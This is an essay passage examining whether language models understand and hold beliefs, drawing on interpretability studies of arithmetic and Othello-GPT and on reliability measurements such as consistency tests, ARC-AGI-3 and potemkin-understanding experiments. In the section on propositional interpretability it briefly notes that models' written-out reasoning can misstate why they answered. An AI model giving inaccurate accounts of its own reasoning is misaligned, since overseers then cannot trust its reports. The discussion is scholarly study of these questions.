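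Some critics think there is little to find. In their view a language model is a practical version of Block's machine, which gets by on remembered text and shallow statistics about words. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, argue that this view has become untenable. They take understanding to be a grasp of connections, and they distinguish three varieties:

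- Conceptual understanding connects the different ways in which one thing can appear. Adly Templeton and colleagues (2024) found a pattern of activity in the model Claude 3 Sonnet that occurs with descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages, and with pictures of it. When they raised this activity to ten times its usual maximum, the model answered a question about its physical form by claiming to be the bridge.
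- State-of-the-world understanding connects things into facts, and can include keeping track of the facts as they change.
- Principled understanding connects many facts through a rule that generates them.

Their main evidence that a model can keep track of changing facts comes from Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a board. One move in Othello can flip many discs, so the list doesn't show directly which colour is on each square. Yet the model produced legal moves, even when the researchers had removed every game with a particular opening move from its training. The researchers could tell from the model's activity what was on each of the 64 squares. When they altered this activity to represent a different disc, the model produced moves that were legal only on the altered board.

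Someone who knows that the model depends on a record of the board has reason to expect it to make legal moves in games nobody has tested it on. That reason is weaker near the end of a game, when the model seems to depend less on the record, perhaps because simpler rules are enough by then.

For principled understanding, Beckmann and Queloz turn to the network that Neel Nanda and colleagues trained on clock arithmetic. Its clock had 113 hours, so 55 + 71 came to 126 − 113 = 13. The network treats each number as an angle and adds numbers by combining rotations. To add a and b, it gives every possible answer c a score that depends on

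cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

where k is the number of times the numbers from 0 to 112 wrap around the circle. The right answer always scores 1, the maximum. With k = 1, an answer that is wrong by 1 scores 0.998, which is too close. With k = 20, to take an invented value, that answer scores only 0.44, but one that is wrong by 17 scores 0.998. If we add the scores for both values of k, the right answer gets 2, while these two wrong answers get about 1.44 and 1.58. The network combined five values of k, which put the right answer clearly ahead.

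The researchers checked this account by disabling the parts that seemed to carry out the method and measuring how well the network did from memory alone. They then disabled the other parts and measured how well it did with the method alone. The network's method is a general procedure in the same sense as Book B. However, the network can receive only 113 × 113 = 12,769 different questions, and the researchers could have tested them all, so inspecting it adds little to what we can predict about it. The inspection matters more as evidence that training can produce a general procedure and that people can recognize one.

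### How a model subtracts 68 from 226

Larger models may do arithmetic quite differently. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, investigated whether language models use a general procedure or remember the answers. They studied four models, chiefly Meta's Llama3-8B, using only sums that the model got right. For each of the four basic operations, they used 100 sums to look for the relevant parts and another 100 to check what they had found. Their method went roughly as follows:

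1. Give the model a sum such as "21 + 17 =" and record the activity of each part.
2. Give it another sum, such as "226 − 68 =", but replace the activity of one part with the recorded activity. If 158 becomes less probable or 38 more probable, that part matters.
3. Keep the parts that matter and set all the others to their average activity. What remained accounted for 96 percent of the model's performance, on a measure of how strongly it favours the right answer.
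4. Repeat the replacement with single neurons in the later layers, where the answer emerges. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough.
5. Plot the activity of each of these neurons against the two numbers in the sum.

Many of the plots had simple patterns. One neuron was active in subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others were active, for example, when one of the numbers was even or when the answer left a certain remainder when divided by a given number. Nikankin and colleagues could match 91 percent of the important neurons to such rules. Several rules apply to 226 − 68, and each gives 158 a little support. The researchers call this mechanism a "bag of heuristics" and regard it as neither a robust algorithm nor plain memory.

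They tested this by switching off all the neurons for one rule at a time. Accuracy on the sums that fell under the rule dropped by an average of 29 points, from an average of 95 percent, and accuracy on the other sums dropped less. They also found that switching off neurons for several of the rules that applied to a given sum lowered accuracy far more than switching off the same number of neurons for rules that didn't apply.

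If the model followed one procedure for every subtraction, as a clerk with a pamphlet does, we would expect the damage to spread more evenly. The test isn't conclusive, because general procedures have specialized parts too. If someone erased the entry for 7 + 8 from Book B, the clerk could still add 12 and 31. The plots are better evidence, since a neuron active for answers between 150 and 180 doesn't look like a step in column subtraction.

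Narrow rules can be reliable in combination. If some neurons correctly determined the last digit of every answer, and others correctly placed every answer between two neighbouring multiples of ten, together they would determine every answer exactly. Beckmann and Queloz describe something similar in Claude 3.5, which adds 36 and 59 by combining an estimate of about 92 with separate calculations of the last digit.

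Llama3-8B makes mistakes because its rules have gaps. For example, a neuron might be active for most even numbers but inactive for 226. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 sums that the model got right with 50 that it got wrong. On average, more rule neurons applied to the sums it got wrong, so a shortage of rules didn't cause the mistakes, but those neurons gave slightly less total support to the right answer. The model is like a copy of Book B with many faint misprints. We should therefore expect errors on sums that nobody has tried, though we can't say which ones without working through the neurons for each sum.

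The way these models process numbers may be part of the explanation. Llama3-8B receives 226 as a single symbol instead of three digits, so its symbols lack the structure that column subtraction needs. Nikankin and colleagues accept that a model that processes one digit at a time might work differently. They also acknowledge that they defined the rules in terms that people find natural, which may not best describe the model. They required the models to answer immediately. A model that writes out its working or uses a calculator depends on other mechanisms, which would need separate inspection.

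Researchers have not settled how language models do arithmetic. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) treats the question as open, citing some studies that found heuristics and others that found more orderly methods, such as separate pathways for different digits.

### From mechanisms to beliefs and goals

A description of neurons may explain how a model subtracts, but ascriptions of mentality usually concern beliefs and goals. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, proposes that researchers look for these directly by identifying a system's propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing, wanting or thinking it 80 percent likely *that* something is the case. Finding concepts isn't enough, because a system in which the concepts *kill* and *humans* are active could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Even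 when we know the whole proposition, we need to know whether the system believes it, wants it to be true or is only supposing it for the sake of argument.

The ideal result would be what Chalmers calls thought logging, a running list of a system's important attitudes. In his example of a chess program, the log might record the goal of winning, then the judgement, held with 80 percent confidence, that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move.

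Chalmers compares this project with earlier ones in philosophy. Davidson wanted to work out from people's behaviour what they believe and mean. In 1974, David Lewis replied with a version in which we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and have to work out his beliefs, desires and meanings. Nobody could do this in practice, because nobody knows all the physical facts about a person. But researchers can know nearly everything about the computation in an AI system, so Chalmers thinks a version of Lewis's task is realistic there.

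A thought log would help with untested cases, just as knowing Ana's beliefs does. It could also settle questions that behaviour alone does not. In the hospital example, a log of what the AI believes about blood pressure and recovery might show which treatment it will choose for patients on the second drug.

No current method comes close to producing a full log. Kevin Meng and colleagues (2022) found where the model GPT-J seemed to store the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and changed Paris to Rome. The edited model even suggested flying to Rome to see the tower, but when given the words "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". The new "belief" combined with others in some cases but not in this obvious one, so it is a weaker example of belief than Ana's belief about her deadline. Othello-GPT is a more convincing case, but the researchers already knew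 which propositions to look for and when they were true. Another method splits a model's activity into millions of features, many of which correspond to concepts such as Rwanda or sadness, but it seldom shows how the model combines them into propositions.

Chalmers points out that the reasoning many models now write out before they answer is often incomplete and can misstate why the model gave its answer. Reading it might still seem easier than thought logging, which he expects to take decades.

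He also considers the objection that AI systems are too unreliable to have beliefs. He replies that people give many wrong answers too, and that a system that gives the same wrong answer every time seems to have a false belief. A system whose answer changes with the wording of the question may be an in-between case, like Schwitzgebel's Juliet.

### People whose brains we haven't inspected

We ascribe understanding to people without examining their brains, so it may seem unfair to ask more of machines. Sloman can agree that behaviour is often enough for people, and he suggests a possible reason. People with very different experiences come to share a great deal of general information, and he thinks this is very likely because biological constraints and social life together lead us to extrapolate from fragmentary evidence in similar ways. If he is right, an interviewer can use her experience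 of other people to predict what an applicant will do, without knowing what the constraints are, as long as she and the applicant share them.

Anyone who gives this reply concedes that, if the interviewer relies on her experience of people, long experience of one kind of system can largely substitute for knowing its design. Experience of a machine could eventually do the same if the machine stayed unchanged for long enough. But companies often replace their models, and a new version may work differently. Sloman also warns that people may extrapolate differently and not notice the disagreement for some time.

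Beckmann and Queloz give another reason to treat language models differently from people. They describe a model as a "motley mix" of mechanisms of very different quality, which work in parallel without much central control. Because models can store so much, success that would show understanding in a person may come from memorized text or a shallow shortcut. People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz think we can override them and look for simpler explanations that cover more cases. This may overrate people, who readily change their choices when someone rewords a question about lives saved. Still, the possibility of memorization or shortcuts is a reason to ask how a model got an answer before we conclude that it will get the next one right.

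### Mechanisms that may not operate elsewhere

Even when researchers find a good mechanism, it may not control what the model does with other inputs. Othello-GPT's record of the board matters less late in the game. Beckmann and Queloz also cite work on models with a mechanism for judging whether an argument is logically valid. When the premises are absurd, mechanisms that respond to the content can overwhelm it, making the model less likely to accept a valid argument.

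The problem of sampling arises here too. Researchers who look for a mechanism using only sums such as "226 − 68 =" have evidence only about sums of that form, and they can answer this objection only by checking other forms. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (Naganna, Sijan and Kalita, 2026) does this for three Llama-3 models, using the same sums as symbols, as lines of Python code and as word problems. Accuracy differs greatly between forms. The largest model got 97 percent of multiplications right in code, 75 percent in symbols and 65 percent in words.

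Naganna and colleagues identified the most important neurons for each form and kept those that all three shared. Switching off the shared neurons degraded performance quickly on every form, while switching off the same number of random neurons had little effect. They then took problems that a model got right in one form and wrong in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. In the largest model, this corrected over 97 percent of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80 to 85 percent of those in multiplication. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the errors come mostly from differences in how active the shared neurons are, not from the use of different neurons.

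The copying experiment provides limited evidence because the neurons are in the later layers, where the right answer is already emerging in the successful run. Copying their activity may therefore just copy the answer. The results from switching neurons off don't have this weakness, and they support the claim that the same neurons matter for all three forms. But the right numbers also have to reach those neurons, and Naganna and colleagues mention an earlier finding that the pathway that carries them there for plain sums fails on word problems and code. A model could therefore have a calculating mechanism that works for every form and still fail on word problems because the right numbers don't reach it.

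An expectation based on a mechanism should therefore be conditional. We can expect the model to do well on a new input if the mechanism receives what it needs and nothing overwhelms it. Finding out when those conditions hold takes more work than reading a pamphlet, but it can show researchers which new inputs to test, just as the proofreader's discovery suggests testing prices that end in 99.

### Searle's objection to any program

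Searle could accept all these results and still deny that any model understands anything. The man in his Chinese room could use the method with 113 hours, working out the cosines on paper, without knowing that the symbols stood for numbers. If no program is enough for understanding, finding a better program inside a model doesn't show that the model understands.

This objection does not affect what we should expect the model to do. If a mechanism gives the right answer for every pair of numbers, it will do so whether or not Searle is right about understanding. Chalmers cites Searle among those who argue that AI systems lack understanding, and suggests that researchers can avoid the dispute by looking for "generalized" attitudes, which don't require a mind and which even a thermostat like McCarthy's has. Researchers can use these attitudes to explain and predict what a system does. Chalmers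 thinks the further question of whether the system also has real beliefs is partly verbal, because there are several notions of belief.

Sloman goes further, because he thinks a machine with enough of his features would understand. He points out that a simulated tornado won't make anyone wet, whereas a robot could obey commands, answer questions and teach people things. He challenges anyone who says this is not enough "to describe precisely what is missing". Searle answers that the symbols mean nothing to the machine, but this is harder to defend once Sloman has offered an account of how they could. Still, being unable to describe what is missing doesn't prove that nothing is. People knew that a fire in a closed box lacked something long before they could describe oxygen, but they had evidence of this because the fire went out. Searle allows that a machine could behave exactly as if it understood,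 so its behaviour might never provide evidence that it lacked anything.

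## The reliability of current AI systems and what it implies about their understanding

Searle's argument concerns a machine that behaves exactly as if it understood. Current AI systems don't behave that well, so we can ask what their failures show about their understanding. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 reveal several kinds of failure, few of which closely match the human failures they resemble. Many of the measurements are of agents, language models that use tools such as a web browser or database to carry out tasks with many steps.

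### Doing the same task again

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used 165 GAIA tasks, which involve browsing the web and handling files, and 26 τ-bench tasks, in which the agent does customer service for an airline. Each agent attempted each task five times.

To measure consistency, they took the proportion p of successful attempts at each task and averaged

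(2p − 1)²

over all the tasks. Suppose two agents both succeed in 60 percent of their attempts. The first always succeeds at the same 60 percent of tasks and always fails at the rest, so it scores 1. The second succeeds at every task three times out of five, so it scores (1.2 − 1)² = 0.04. We can learn which tasks to give the first agent, but not the second. If the second agent's chance of success is always 60 percent and its attempts are independent, it has a 99 percent chance of completing a task at least once in five attempts, but only an 8 percent chance of completing it every time.

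All 15 models had low consistency. Accuracy has risen a lot in two years, but an overall measure of reliability, which also covers rewording and confidence, has risen only moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA.

These failures resemble slips, since an agent that fails at a task often succeeds on another attempt. A single failure is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the ability. But the causes are different. The researchers turned off the randomness models normally use to choose words where they could, and they suggest that the remaining variation comes from things like rounding in the arithmetic and how busy the server is. We also don't know how people would score, because nobody can test a person five times from the same starting point. Ben, for example, remembers his first count of the coins when he starts the second.

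Some inconsistency is also compatible with mentality. Agents usually chose similar kinds of action on each attempt but took them in a different order, which a goal-achiever can do as long as it keeps its goal. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of doing a task. High consistency doesn't suggest a mind, since a lookup table with one reply for each input would be perfectly consistent.

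### Errors that repeat and errors that scatter

Suppose there are 213 coins in the till. One cashier always gets 210, because he is wrong about how many coins a sealed roll holds. Another gets 210 half the time and 216 the other half. Their average squared error is 9 in both cases, but only the first cashier makes the same mistake every time. *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026) separates these two kinds of error in AI systems with a standard formula:

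error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and variance measures how much the answers scatter. The error is the squared bias plus the variance, which is 3² + 0 = 9 for the first cashier and 0² + 9 = 9 for the second. The paper defines "error-incoherence" as the fraction of the error that comes from variance, so it is 0 for the first cashier and 1 for the second.

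The paper compares failures from bias to the steady pursuit of a wrong goal, and failures from variance to industrial accidents. It reports that models' failures became more incoherent the longer they spent reasoning and acting, and that larger models were more incoherent in some settings. This fits a theory that entities become harder to describe by a single goal as they become more intelligent.

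Because error-incoherence is the fraction of error that comes from variance, it can rise while a system improves. Suppose a cashier has a bias of 3 and a variance of 1. His total error is the squared bias plus the variance, or 10, and a tenth of it comes from variance. If someone tells him how many coins the roll holds, his bias disappears and his variance stays the same. His error falls to 1, but his error-incoherence rises from 10 percent to 100 percent. Likewise, a larger model may have higher error-incoherence because its systematic errors have shrunk faster than its random ones.

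The kind of error also affects which beliefs we can ascribe to someone. If a cashier always miscounts the coins as 210, we can say what false belief he has and predict his next count. If his answers vary, he may still be able to count, but we have less reason to say he has a settled opinion about how many coins there are.

AI systems also succeed less often at longer tasks. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, defines a task's length as the time a skilled person would need for it, and estimates the length at which a model's success rate drops to a given level. In late 2025, it estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed half the time at tasks of 4 hours 49 minutes, but 80 percent of the time only at tasks of 27 minutes. The 50 percent estimate was very uncertain, ranging from under 2 hours to over 20. By May 2026, METR put the 50 percent length for a newer model, Claude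 Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, the limit of what its tasks can reliably measure.

Agents don't tire, but a longer task gives them more chances to go wrong. Toby Ord suggested in 2025 that the chance of failure might be about the same for every minute of the task. If so, the 80 percent length for Opus 4.5 should have been

289 × ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 ≈ 93 minutes.

The estimate of 27 minutes is much shorter. Even allowing for the uncertainty, this suggests that task length is not the only cause of failure, and that some tasks a person would finish in half an hour are hard for the model.

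### Rewording the request

Rabanser and colleagues also gave agents five paraphrases of each task. For example, a customer might write "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". Some models did much worse with the new wording, although the latest ones generally showed a modest improvement. Most models coped well when the researchers made the agents' tools fail a fifth of the time or changed the format of the data. We would be surprised if a human employee could work around a broken database but struggled with a reworded request.

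People are also sensitive to wording, as Tversky and Kahneman showed, but not in the same cases as language models. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) reports tests of several language models for human biases. The DeepSeek models avoided risk whether a problem was described in terms of gains or losses, so they did not reproduce the framing effect. In another scenario, about 45 percent of people typically refuse a vaccine, which psychologists explain as a preference for harm by inaction over harm by action, but five of the models refused it between 0.2 and 9.4 percent of the time.

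Other models have failed to respond to changes in wording that should have affected their answers. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) describes an experiment that changed a few words in moral scenarios. People thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones. The four models tested largely rated the two campaigns as equally moral. All four are now old, so newer models may do better.

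Resisting a framing effect doesn't count against a model's understanding. The differences between model and human errors matter because we often excuse errors that most people make. We know from experience that someone swayed by a change of wording about lives saved can still run a business or bring up children. We have no such experience of people who fail to notice the difference between rightful and wrongful conviction, so we can't assume that this failure leaves other abilities intact.

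### Knowing when an answer is likely to be wrong

A person who slips can often notice the error without being told. To see whether agents had any comparable ability, Rabanser and colleagues asked them to rate their confidence after each task. A well-calibrated agent has succeeded at, for instance, 80 percent of the tasks it rates at 80 percent. Recent models are noticeably better calibrated than older ones.

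Good calibration is not enough to identify failures. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80 percent of its tasks and gives a confidence rating of 80 percent every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its ratings are useless for finding the tasks it failed. Agents have generally become better at rating their successes higher than their failures on the airline tasks but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models have become worse at it.

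Part of the apparent overconfidence came from errors in the test. The airline set originally had 50 tasks, but other researchers found errors in 24 of them, including wrong answer keys. An agent that solved one of these tasks and was confident in its answer looked overconfident. Calibration improved when Rabanser and colleagues left these tasks out.

*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) contrasts people's ability to withhold judgement with models' "structural inability not to produce an answer". This is too strong, because the text a model has to produce can be "I don't know". The measurements support only the weaker claim that models' confidence is often a poor guide to which of their answers are wrong.

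### Cases that developers did not anticipate

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce it by building in knowledge or supplying enough training examples. He distinguished handling situations that are new to the system from handling those that are also new to its developers. He called the second developer-aware generalization, and it is very close to what Sloman thought we could not rely on the lookup table to do.

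Chollet designed a set of puzzles called ARC to test this. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. The best models now solve nearly all the puzzles in the first version. A third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. People can solve all the games. The best AI score at release was below 1 percent, but in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent.

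The games in this test are not public, so a model can't simply have stored the solutions. This makes the improvement good evidence against the view that nothing in these systems can deal with a new game. It is weaker evidence of developer-aware generalization, because developers could train their models on similar games once the format was public. The games were therefore less unexpected to developers in September than in March. Any published test has this problem, and only a new kind of test would be as unexpected again.

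### Help from people and software

Astra scored 99.9 percent on the same day with different supporting software. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, compares models using the lower score because the software behind that score works the same way for every company's model. The higher score comes from software with features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps available during a long task.

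If these features only help the model keep track of what it has already seen, the lower score understates what the model can do, much as a mental arithmetic test understates what an accountant can do with pencil and paper. But the higher score measures the model and the software together, so someone who plans to use Astra with other software should not rely on a score of 99.9 percent.

Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that people had intervened in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully. We can't tell from the figure alone what these people contributed. If they gave an agent permission to open a file, the agent still did the work. If they pointed out that it was solving the wrong problem, they supplied some of the intelligence, like the person at the other end of Block's two-way radio. Either way, we can't infer from these successes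 how the agents would do alone.

Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants became popular despite being unreliable because programmers check the code before using it. An agent that unpredictably fails at a tenth of its tasks may be a useful assistant, but they consider it unacceptable if nobody checks its work. This is a practical judgement about when to rely on the agent, whose beliefs and abilities are the same whether or not anyone checks its work.

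### Passing exams written for people

Exams can test people's understanding with a few questions because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables, instead of five, seven and five, will make the same mistake in every haiku. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that such exams are valid for language models only if the models misunderstand things in the same ways people do.

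They define an interpretation of a concept as a function f that marks each relevant piece of text as valid (1) or invalid (0). The correct interpretation is f*, and F_h is the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions S such that

if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

A person who answers every question in a keystone correctly must understand the concept. The same is true of a model if models and people have the same possible interpretations of the concept. But a model might have an interpretation that no person has, which lets it answer every question in the keystone correctly and still get other questions wrong because it doesn't understand the concept. The researchers call this potemkin understanding, after the villages with fake fronts that Potemkin is said to have built.

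The reasoning is sound, and it also applies to Dennett's claim that a few questions can reveal a wide range of abilities. But it doesn't require F_l and F_h to be the same. Even if models had very strange misunderstandings, the exam would still be valid if each one led to a wrong answer somewhere in S. Its validity therefore depends on whether models have misunderstandings that it doesn't catch.

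"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The initial test of understanding was to define each concept, and the models did so correctly 94.2 percent of the time. Each model then did three tasks using the concepts it had defined correctly. In one example, GPT-4o explained the ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote a verse in which the words that should have rhymed did not, and then correctly answered that they did not rhyme.

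Two further tests did not need human graders and included two more models. In the first, the model wrote an example or a non-example of a concept and then, in a separate conversation, judged whether what it had written was an example. In the second, the model started with an exam question it had answered correctly, wrote five related questions, answered them and graded its answers. The researchers doubled some of the published rates so that 1 always meant doing no better than guessing.

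| What the model had to do | Published rate | Proportion wrong or inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether something is an example | 0.55 | About 28% |
| Write an example that meets certain conditions | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit something so that it becomes an example or stops being one | 0.40 | 40% |
| Judge its own examples | 0.22 | 11% |
| Grade its own answers to related questions | 0.62 | 31% |

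*Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that students often memorize definitions they can't apply, so a correct definition doesn't prove understanding even in people. It also criticizes the lack of a human comparison group and says that the doubling makes the results look worse. The post halves all the rates to correct for this, but the researchers had not doubled the rates for writing and editing, where about 40 percent of the answers were wrong.

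The objection about memorized definitions is a good one, since Ana could recite the new deadline without using it, and a student can do the same with the definition of a haiku. Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They tried a larger keystone, which required correct decisions about several examples as well as a correct definition, but it helped only modestly. However, they counted a model as understanding a concept only if it then got ten more questions right. A model that is right 90 percent of the time has only a 35 percent chance of doing that (0.9^10), so this standard would fail many systems that make occasional slips.

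Some of the tasks also made demands that had little to do with the concept. In game theory, a model might have to invent a game with a certain number of best outcomes and no repeated payoffs. In literature, it might have to write an example about friendship that used dialogue and contained the word "gravity". A person who understood the concept might fail such tasks, especially without a second draft. Two of the models failed every writing task in game theory, but one of them, Gemini 2.0, failed only 18 percent of those about psychological biases.

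The last test in the table has a similar problem. The researchers sometimes asked a model to write a slightly wrong answer, to check that it didn't approve of everything. If it accidentally wrote a right answer and then graded it as right, they counted this as a misunderstanding. That might help explain a pattern that the post describes as puzzling. Models trained to reason at length rarely disagreed with their own examples (under 2 percent for o3-mini), but they did no better than the others at grading their own answers.

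These objections make the exact rates hard to interpret, but they don't remove the gap between defining a concept and recognizing examples of it. Deciding whether something is an example requires few unrelated skills, yet the models got it wrong 28 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. So they could do more than recite definitions, but much less than we would expect of a person who had explained the concept well. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones may do much better. We would have to test that directly, since the argument gives us reason not to take good exam results on trust.

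### How people extend a model's success

Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan studied what people expect of language models in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024). They showed people how a model or a person had answered one question, then asked whether the same model or person would answer another correctly, collecting about 19,000 judgements across 79 kinds of task. People were fairly consistent in how they predicted success on one question from success on another, but the models' performance often did not fit the pattern.

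Vafa and colleagues found that when mistakes were heavily penalized, more capable models such as GPT-4 sometimes did worse than less capable ones on the questions people chose to give them. For example, suppose a right answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 30. One model can answer 95 out of 100 questions correctly, and its successes are so impressive that people trust it with all 100. It scores 95 − 150 = −55 points. Another can answer only 60, but it fails in such obvious ways that people trust it with just 50 questions, all of which it can answer. It scores 50 points.

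When we say someone understands contract law, we are also predicting that they would see the problem with a badly drafted lease. If we say a model understands contract law because it passed a law exam, we are making the same prediction on much weaker grounds.

### Whether models have beliefs

*Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines what it calls the robustness strategy, which uses failures to argue against ascribing mental abilities to language models. The argument is that a model with some ability should do well at every kind of task for which that ability is enough. If it fails at one such task, we should be less confident that it has the ability, because the ability no longer best explains its successes. The paper compares this to the case of a tutor whose student does well on the tutor's own arithmetic tests but no better than chance on anyone else's.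 The tutor will reasonably suspect that the student has memorized the answers or cheated.

Grzankowski and colleagues accept this form of argument but think people apply it too quickly. One of their replies draws on the distinction between competence and performance. Models used to miscount the letter "r" in "strawberry", but they receive the word in chunks instead of letters, so the failure is more like poor eyesight than poor counting. They also reply that people fail in similar ways. Many people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, even though they know it was Noah's Ark.

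They compare this to a riddle in which a boy's father has just died and a surgeon can't operate on the boy because he is the surgeon's son. The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models gave this answer even when the riddle was changed so that the mother had died. Both errors may come from matching a question too quickly to a familiar answer. Most people see their mistake as soon as someone mentions Noah, so to find out whether the errors are alike in other ways, we should check whether a model corrects itself as easily.

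*Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) likewise denies that failure at particular tasks shows that a model lacks an ability in general. It maintains that cognition is not all or nothing, and that it is premature to dismiss the possibility that models understand. Neither paper denies that failures can be evidence, and Grzankowski and colleagues say that a sufficiently catastrophic pattern of errors could be strong evidence against an ability.

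Their positive view, "modest inflationism", is that we can sometimes ascribe beliefs, desires and knowledge to models, but should be more careful about ascribing consciousness. They argue that some plausible accounts of belief are undemanding. On one, based on the philosopher Jerry Fodor's work, a belief is an internal state that represents something as being the case and has the right effects on other states and on behaviour. They argue that such a state would be a genuine mental state of a simpler kind, even if it lacked the feelings and self-awareness that go with many human beliefs.

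This is a reasonable use of the word "belief", but a model's failures are still evidence about whether it has a particular belief. A state with the right effects has to influence more than one answer. If a model can define a haiku but can't use the definition to recognize one, the state behind the definition lacks some of the effects that a belief about haikus should have. Under modest inflationism, we can therefore ascribe a belief to a model only after checking how much of the model's behavior the supposed belief influences.

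Van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, offer a more practical defence. Like Dennett, they hold that we ascribe mental states because doing so helps us predict behaviour, and they ask when it would be reasonable to do the same for models. They also point out that we are much more forgiving of people's errors than of models' errors. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, similarly proposes that we look for good explanatory reasons to view an AI system as an agent with beliefs and goals. On such views, a failure matters when it shows that ascribing mental states to a system is a poor way to predict or explain its behaviour. The results of Vafa and colleagues are a warning that people who treat a model like a person can predict its behaviour badly without realizing it.

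Others object that a model's outputs do not reflect stable inner states. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) says that it is a mistake to treat a model as a unified subject with stable beliefs, goals and feelings, an impression that interfaces and training encourage. It also rejects the view that models merely manipulate symbols. It credits them with substantial "functional understanding in bounded domains", but denies that they have the kind of stable internal state that human-like understanding would need. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the stronger view of Goddu and colleagues that current models have no genuine beliefs or understanding at all. It contrasts this with a proposal by Yildirim and Paul that models have "instrumental knowledge", made up of statistical connections that support useful predictions.

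The objection about stability is plausible for a model that starts afresh in every conversation, but less so for some agents. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) discuss agents that live in a simulated town called Smallville. Each agent has a file that records its goals and observations, and a language model uses the file to plan the agent's day. One agent, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited every resident, asked what activities they would like and included their suggestions in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini conclude that this agent has beliefs and desires according to most theories, including those on which a belief is a disposition to act in certain ways.

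The file makes the goal stable in the sense that it is still there the next day. The goal also had the effects that a desire should have, since it shaped a long series of conversations. But the agent depends on a language model to read the file and act on it. If the model planned the party on three days out of five and ignored it on the others, the goal would be in the file all week, but it would be harder to say that the agent wanted to hold a party.

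Models are also less stable on some questions than on others. A model could answer "Paris" however it is asked for the capital of France, and might use this fact correctly when planning a train journey. The same model might call a business plan excellent or hopeless depending on how the question was worded. If so, the objection applies to its opinion of the business plan but not to its belief about Paris. Schwitzgebel treats Juliet's belief that the races are equal in intelligence in the same way, but her other beliefs are not in doubt, whereas we have to check many of a model's beliefs one at a time.
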